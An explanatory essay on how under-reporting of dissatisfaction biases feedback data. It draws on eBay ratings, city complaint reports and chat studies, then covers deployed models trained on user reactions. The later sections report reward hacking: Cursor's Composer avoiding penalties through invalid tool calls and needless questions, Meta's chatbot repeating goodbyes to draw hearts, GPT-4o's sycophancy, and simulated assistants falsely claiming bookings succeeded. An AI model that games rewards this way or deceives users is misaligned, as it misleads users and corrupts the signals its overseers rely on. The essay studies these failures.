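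Some users don't answer surveys either. If 40% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users answered, about 15% of the answers would come from dissatisfied users, and the operator would estimate c at 0.30. Some researchers have therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on people answering questions.

### Silence on eBay

The auction site eBay let the buyer and seller in each sale rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 sales of rare coins from 2002. Buyers left 34,614 ratings, of which 99% were positive and 354 were neutral or negative. In the other 16,448 sales, the buyer left no rating. Counting silence as approval would give an approval rate of 99.3%.

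Dellarocas and Wood prove that ratings alone can't determine how many traders were satisfied, so they assume that each trader was satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, and either gave the matching rating or stayed silent. Their first model also assumes that, given how the sale went for each side, the two traders decided independently whether to rate. The next table compares the number of sales in each group with the number we would expect if one side's silence were unrelated to the other's.

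| Who left a rating | Sales | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29,139 | 26,818 |
| Only the seller | 10,422 | 12,743 |
| Only the buyer | 5,475 | 7,796 |
| Neither | 6,026 | 3,705 |

The buyer and seller both stayed silent in about 2,300 more sales than expected. In this model, only the outcome of the sale can link their silences, so the excess counts as evidence that some sales disappointed both of them.

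But traders may also rate because their partner has just rated them. A more detailed model uses the time of each rating and lets it change what the partner does next. It gives these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's verdict | Share of buyers | Chance of rating if the seller hasn't yet |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

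About 10,800 buyers were therefore dissatisfied, and 354 of them left a neutral or negative rating, so c is about 3%. The 79% estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 97%, and the first model's estimate was 41%. But in both models, very dissatisfied buyers were far more likely to leave a rating than mildly dissatisfied ones. The log doesn't record how dissatisfied a silent buyer was, so this is selection not at random.

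An estimated 63% of silent eBay buyers were dissatisfied, compared with an estimated 21% of all buyers. The share was higher among silent buyers because most satisfied buyers left a rating. In a log that records only complaints, silent users are slightly less likely to be dissatisfied than users overall. The eBay result therefore doesn't show that most silent chat users are unhappy.

Nobody asked the silent buyers what they thought, and both sides could have stayed silent after a good sale for other reasons. For example, eBay counted repeated ratings from the same partner as one, so when a collector bought five coins from one dealer, neither had much reason to rate all five sales. If the models counted some of these silences as disappointment, the true c was higher than 3%.

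The study also found that once a seller had given a positive rating, and so could no longer retaliate with a negative one, very dissatisfied buyers left ratings at 2.5 times their earlier rate. The rate for mildly dissatisfied buyers fell to about a third of what it had been, apparently because they were returning the favour. Chat users don't have to fear a bad rating from the assistant, so one of the reasons eBay buyers stayed silent doesn't apply to them.

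Very dissatisfied buyers were also more willing to criticise sellers who already had negative ratings, and those sellers disappointed more buyers. This fits Kato, Teshima and Honda's invariance-of-order assumption, under which ranking sellers by complaints gives the correct order but makes the differences between them look larger than they are.

### Several witnesses to one problem

City governments rely on residents to report fallen trees and potholes. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or residents who seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations using repeated reports of the same problem. The first report shows that the problem exists, and later ones show how readily people report it.

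The method assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently at a constant rate λ. For each problem, the researchers count the further reports between the first report and a later date, usually the city's inspection. The estimate is

**λ = (total further reports) / (total days of observation)**

Suppose residents send 200 further reports about 100 fallen branches, over observation periods that add up to 1,000 days. Then λ is 0.2 reports per day, and a new branch waits five days on average for its first report. A branch that lies for T days gets at least one report with probability 1 − exp(−λT), which corresponds to e(x). For T = 10, this is 86%. In a neighbourhood where λ is 0.05, it is 39%. The count has to start after the first report because problems that nobody reported are missing from the data.

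Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The table gives the estimated average wait for a first report.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

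People reported the same kind of problem about twice as fast in Manhattan as in Queens, and some smaller areas differed by a factor of three. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. Reporting speed varied even more between kinds of problem, partly because root and sewer damage is often underground. Data from Chicago also showed faster reporting of urgent problems and large differences between neighbourhoods.

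The areas that reported fastest had slightly fewer reported problems per tree, so an official who took low counts as reluctance to report would have tended to pick the wrong areas.

Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, allowed a partial check of the predicted delays because the researchers knew roughly when the damage had occurred. When they grouped the incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and actual averages was 0.88. For single incidents it was only 0.20. Under the model, individual delays depend heavily on chance, so they are hard to predict even if λ is right. The check therefore mainly supports the predicted averages.

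One weakness is that about two thirds of problems in the main model can't receive a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests. Repeated reports can't show how quickly people report these problems.

The method works for problems that several people can come across independently. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't easily extend to private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. Most chat failures are private because only one user sees the answer, but sometimes an assistant gives many people the same wrong answer. Suppose a complaint leads the operator to discover that 501 users received the same wrong date for a tax deadline, and 25 of the other 500 also objected. The propensity to report this error is about 5%. The operator has to leave out the complaint that led to the discovery, just as the city method leaves out the first report. Errors that nobody reports would never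 enter the calculation, so the average propensity for discovered errors would probably be higher than the average for all errors.

### Asking ChatGPT users what they did

The most direct way to measure the propensity in chat is to start with users who say they were dissatisfied and see what they did next. *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with paid volunteers. Each participant searched the last 30 days of their ChatGPT history for responses that had dissatisfied them, then picked out the later message in which they had tried to fix the problem or, if there was none, explained why. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 377 responses reported by 94 users. All were written by GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

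Users often did nothing about their dissatisfaction, and when they did try to resolve a problem, they failed 72% of the time. People who knew little about language models were especially likely to do nothing or to reuse a prompt. A log would therefore tend to under-represent inexperienced users' dissatisfaction.

This design would probably overestimate c. Participants had to find the failures in their history, and the researchers removed conversations that participants remembered poorly. Memorable failures are likely to be worse than average, and on eBay the worst outcomes drew the most complaints. The study also can't be used to estimate the share of all responses that fail, because participants submitted only conversations that contained a failure.

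Different failures bothered users to different degrees. Misunderstood requests were the most common problem, at 32%. Inaccurate information made up 16% of problems but had the highest average severity, 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for answers that were too general or unoriginal. If severity affects complaints in chat as it did on eBay, the complaints in a log will overrepresent inaccurate answers and underrepresent general or unoriginal ones.

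Some of the missing complaints may be detectable in the conversation. When Saito and colleagues reused these conversations, one method that looks for unusual messages scored 20.0% using only the user's latest message, barely above the 17.8% expected from guessing. It scored 32.8% when it also used the user's previous message. The dissatisfied messages that benefited from including the previous message averaged 10 words, while messages that scored high with or without it averaged 28.

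In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals. A satisfaction survey therefore can't show how often answers were wrong, even with better sampling.

### Return visits and mouse movements

Silent users still leave traces in what they do next. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that messages of frustration, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest signs that a student would not stay engaged. This suggests a way to estimate how many silent users were dissatisfied. Suppose 80% of satisfied users come back within a month, compared with 40% of those who complained and 69.8% of silent users. If dissatisfied users are equally likely to return whether or not they complained, the dissatisfied share of silent users is

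**(80 − 69.8) / (80 − 40) = 25.5%**

That assumption is doubtful, because a user who bothers to complain may still hope for a better answer. If only 20% of silent dissatisfied users return, the same figures imply that 17% of silent users were dissatisfied, and c rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The operator also needs the return rate of satisfied users, which a complaint log doesn't contain.

Websites can record mouse movements even from users who never return. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang and colleagues recorded 59 paid workers as they asked language models about topics of their choice. The website logged the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of the worker's gaze direction about ten times a second. Workers had to rate each answer, or choose between two, before asking the next question, so there were no silent users.

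A model using both gaze and mouse data predicted which of two answers a worker preferred with 64% accuracy. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. People tended to spend longer on the answer they liked, and had to use the mouse to scroll through long answers. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features partly using the data they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

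A weak signal can be useful for estimating averages, because the operator can collect it from every user. Suppose a classifier is right 64% of the time, whichever answer the user prefers. If 70% of users prefer answer A, it will classify 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 56%, as preferring A. An operator who knows the error rate can recover the 70% figure, but needs about 15 times as many users to match the precision of stated preferences. The error rate must also be the same outside the experiment, which is uncertain because participants were paid to read and compare two answers and ordinary users aren't. Preferring one answer to another also doesn't show whether either was good enough.

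### From these studies to a value for chat

None of these studies gives a value of c that a chat operator could use directly. The eBay estimate of 3% is for public ratings of strangers, while chat users can object in private and may get a better answer by doing so. Feedback buttons are closer to eBay's ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If 30% of users are dissatisfied, c for the thumbs-down button is at most 10%, even if every press is a thumbs-down. Complaints in follow-up messages were more common in the WildChat and LMSYS counts, so c for messages should be higher.

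The evidence that e(x) varies is stronger than the evidence for any one value of c. Reporting rates differed by a factor of two or three between neighbourhoods, and by much more between mild and severe dissatisfaction on eBay. Suppose chat users complained at the eBay rates, and a model left 900 users mildly dissatisfied and 100 very dissatisfied. Halving the number of very dissatisfied users would cut complaints by 37% but the total number of dissatisfied users by only 5%. The eBay rates may not apply to chat, but an operator could check for this pattern by asking a random sample of users how dissatisfied they were and comparing their answers with the logged complaints.

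## What happened when models were trained on users' reactions

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on labels they had hidden themselves. Several companies have trained deployed models on real users' behavior, and a few have published what went wrong.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Each round of training for Composer, Cursor's coding model, starts with billions of tokens (pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and the training program uses these to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious decline. Because a round takes only about five hours, the reactions are to almost the same model that the training updates. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Short rounds also leave less time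 for users' likelihood of complaining to change, but they don't reveal what that likelihood is.

The 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages comes from an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The test measured s = ey, so dissatisfaction (y) could have risen while these messages fell. If dissatisfied users had become 10% less likely to complain (a lower e), dissatisfaction would have risen by 7.6% (0.9687/0.9 = 1.076). The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have put some users in a better mood without improving the code.

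The 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the codebase may reflect which edits the model attempts, although the measure doesn't depend on complaints. Suppose users request 800 simple edits and 200 risky ones, and that 90% of the simple edits and 50% of the risky ones stay, or 82% overall. If the model stops attempting 55 of the risky edits, the share that stays rises to 83.9%, a relative gain of 2.3%, even though no edit has improved. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many edits each version made in the test. The measure also counts edits that stay only because nobody has noticed a bug in them.

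### Two ways that Composer avoided penalties

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and training then made invalid calls more common on tasks the model was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model fails a task with probability q. An attempt then earns 1 − 2q on average. Invalid calls were discarded, and in the simplest form of training a discarded example has no effect, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. An invalid call therefore earns more than an average attempt whenever q is above one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In this illustration they would earn −1, so an attempt would be better unless failure were certain.

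The exploit lowered e, here the chance that a failure reaches the training data. An invalid call leaves the task undone, so y is close to 1, but the discard rule set e to zero. Dropping unclear cases is safe only if the reason for dropping them is unrelated to the outcome, and here the model's output determined which cases Cursor dropped. The fix was possible because software can recognise an invalid call, but the same approach doesn't work for dissatisfied users who say nothing, because software can't identify them.

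In the second exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code. A question can lower y by preventing a mistake when the request is ambiguous, but it wastes the user's time when the request is clear. A reward based on edits doesn't record that failure, so e is again zero for that part of the reward. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making far fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

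Jackson and colleagues don't describe the faulty reward in detail, but they say that its incentive to hold back "never reverses". Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows how an incentive can reverse. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns

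**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

so the model does best to hold back only when p is below 25%. If accepted suggestions earned nothing, the result would be −0.25(1 − p). That is never above zero, so the model could do no better than to stay silent every time.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted a quarter of suggestions before, the number they rejected would have fallen from 750 to about 537 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

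Cursor considers exploits a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users still need working code, so Jackson and colleagues view each exploit as a bug report. This argument works for failures that users notice and react to. Their further claim that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward captures what users want. The report also gives limited evidence that users expose exploits, since Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code.

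### When accepting takes a key press

The reward for Cursor's Tab counts an unaccepted suggestion as a failure, which is the opposite of treating silence as approval. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. Its editor plug-in records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds.

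This rule is more reasonable for code completion than for chat, because a user who wants the suggested code has to press Tab to insert it, which records most satisfied users' approval. The rule still counts someone who spends 12 seconds reading a long suggestion as having rejected it. The demonstration didn't test how much such errors matter, because RLinf had too few users and had a language model score every completion instead, leaving no silence to interpret. In that experiment, a small coding model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10.

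Even a correctly recorded acceptance may not mean that the code was useful. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for accepted characters that remain in the code, a measure similar to Cursor's persistent edits.

### One Love reaction in a thousand messages

Meta AI users get nothing in return for sending a heart, unlike programmers who press Tab to accept a code suggestion. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, and Meta labeled all the others 0 when training its reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how heavily predicted Love reactions were weighted in training. All three were also trained with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

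| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 9.7% gain had a p-value of 0.034, but it is less certain than that because Meta randomly assigned users to versions and then calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, even though one user can send many prompts. By the same calculation, the 28% gain is well beyond what chance would explain.

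Much of the 28% rise in Love reactions probably came from satisfied users becoming more willing to react, rather than from more users being satisfied. Suppose that only satisfied users send Love reactions and that 70% of users were satisfied with the baseline. Then, for each prompt, about one satisfied user in 700 sent a reaction. Satisfaction would have had to rise from 70% to 90% to explain the whole gain, and if it started above 78%, it would have had to pass 100%. Meanwhile, the helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on annotators' judgments, fell.

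The responses changed in ways that fit this explanation. They became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This was the most obvious exploit, but it accounts for little of the gain. The extra goodbyes would raise the total by only about 2% if they also drew hearts at twice the average rate.

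Both versions of Meta's chatbot trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users tended to give Love reactions at the end of a conversation, and a question kept the conversation open. Composer had asked more questions after training because asking one avoided a penalty for bad code. How often a model asks questions can therefore depend on which reaction the company records.

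The Love reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward. The model was also not good at telling factual answers from false ones. One likely reason is that nearly all answers of both kinds were labeled 0. It still predicted users' reactions very well. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions.

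Meta gave user reactions a smaller role in a separate line of social chatbots, which it released between July 2024 and April 2025. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found reactions too noisy to be the main reward, so they used annotators' preferences instead. They also labeled a missing reaction as 0. They tried five signals and kept two for selecting training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The second signal counts it as a failure when a user gets what they need and leaves. It also favors keeping conversations going, whereas the Love reward favored ending them.

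### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

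A flattering answer can raise the share of satisfied users who press thumbs-up. It can also win approval from a user who would object if they learned the advice was bad. If D is defined as the user's verdict after learning this, the answer lowers e without lowering y. The A/B test before release couldn't separate these effects from real improvement, because it relied on similar evidence, including thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

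### Simulations before and after

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one test, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it hadn't tried to book, or talked the user out of the trip.

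When a model falsely claims success, the failure remains but e falls, because the user doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about. Composer's invalid tool calls also lowered e, but they did so by keeping failures out of the training data. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. In a separate test of a therapy chatbot, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with the rest, so an average over all users would barely have shown the problem.

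Later simulations had less uniform results. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a model on its own highest-rated conversations with simulated users. Its score on a deception test was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were and 36.5% when all were. The overall rise is clear, but the drop when the biased share went from 10% to 20% makes the effect of a small biased group uncertain.

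In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in adapted versions of three of Williams and colleagues' tests. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy test but more in the general advice and politics tests. In the therapy and advice tests, models could also raise the simulated reward without doing harm, by asking the user a question.

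None of these experiments used real users, and simulated ones may be easier to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between the model that supplied their rewards and a second model. The simulations show that models can learn these strategies when feedback rewards them, but not how often real users' feedback rewards them.

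### What the company reports can show

An A/B test with random assignment can show that a new version changed users' reactions, but it can show that training on reactions caused the change only if the other version had the same training without them. Meta's baseline met that condition. Cursor reports no such comparison and gives neither the number of users nor the uncertainty of its results, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from live feedback or from chance.

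Users also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better in an A/B test by leading users to send prompts it handles well, even if its answer to any given prompt is no better. For example, if a coding assistant fails at large tasks, its users may start to request only small ones. Complaints would fall and users would keep more of its edits, but the large tasks would still not get done.

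Even without a comparison group, one documented exploit is enough to show that a discard rule can teach a deployed model to produce invalid tool calls, or that rewarding hearts can teach it to say goodbye too often. But such cases can't show how common exploits are, because companies can report only the ones they find. Cursor could see the number of edits falling, but an exploit that made bugs harder to notice could have reduced complaints and increased persistent edits, and both would have looked like progress.
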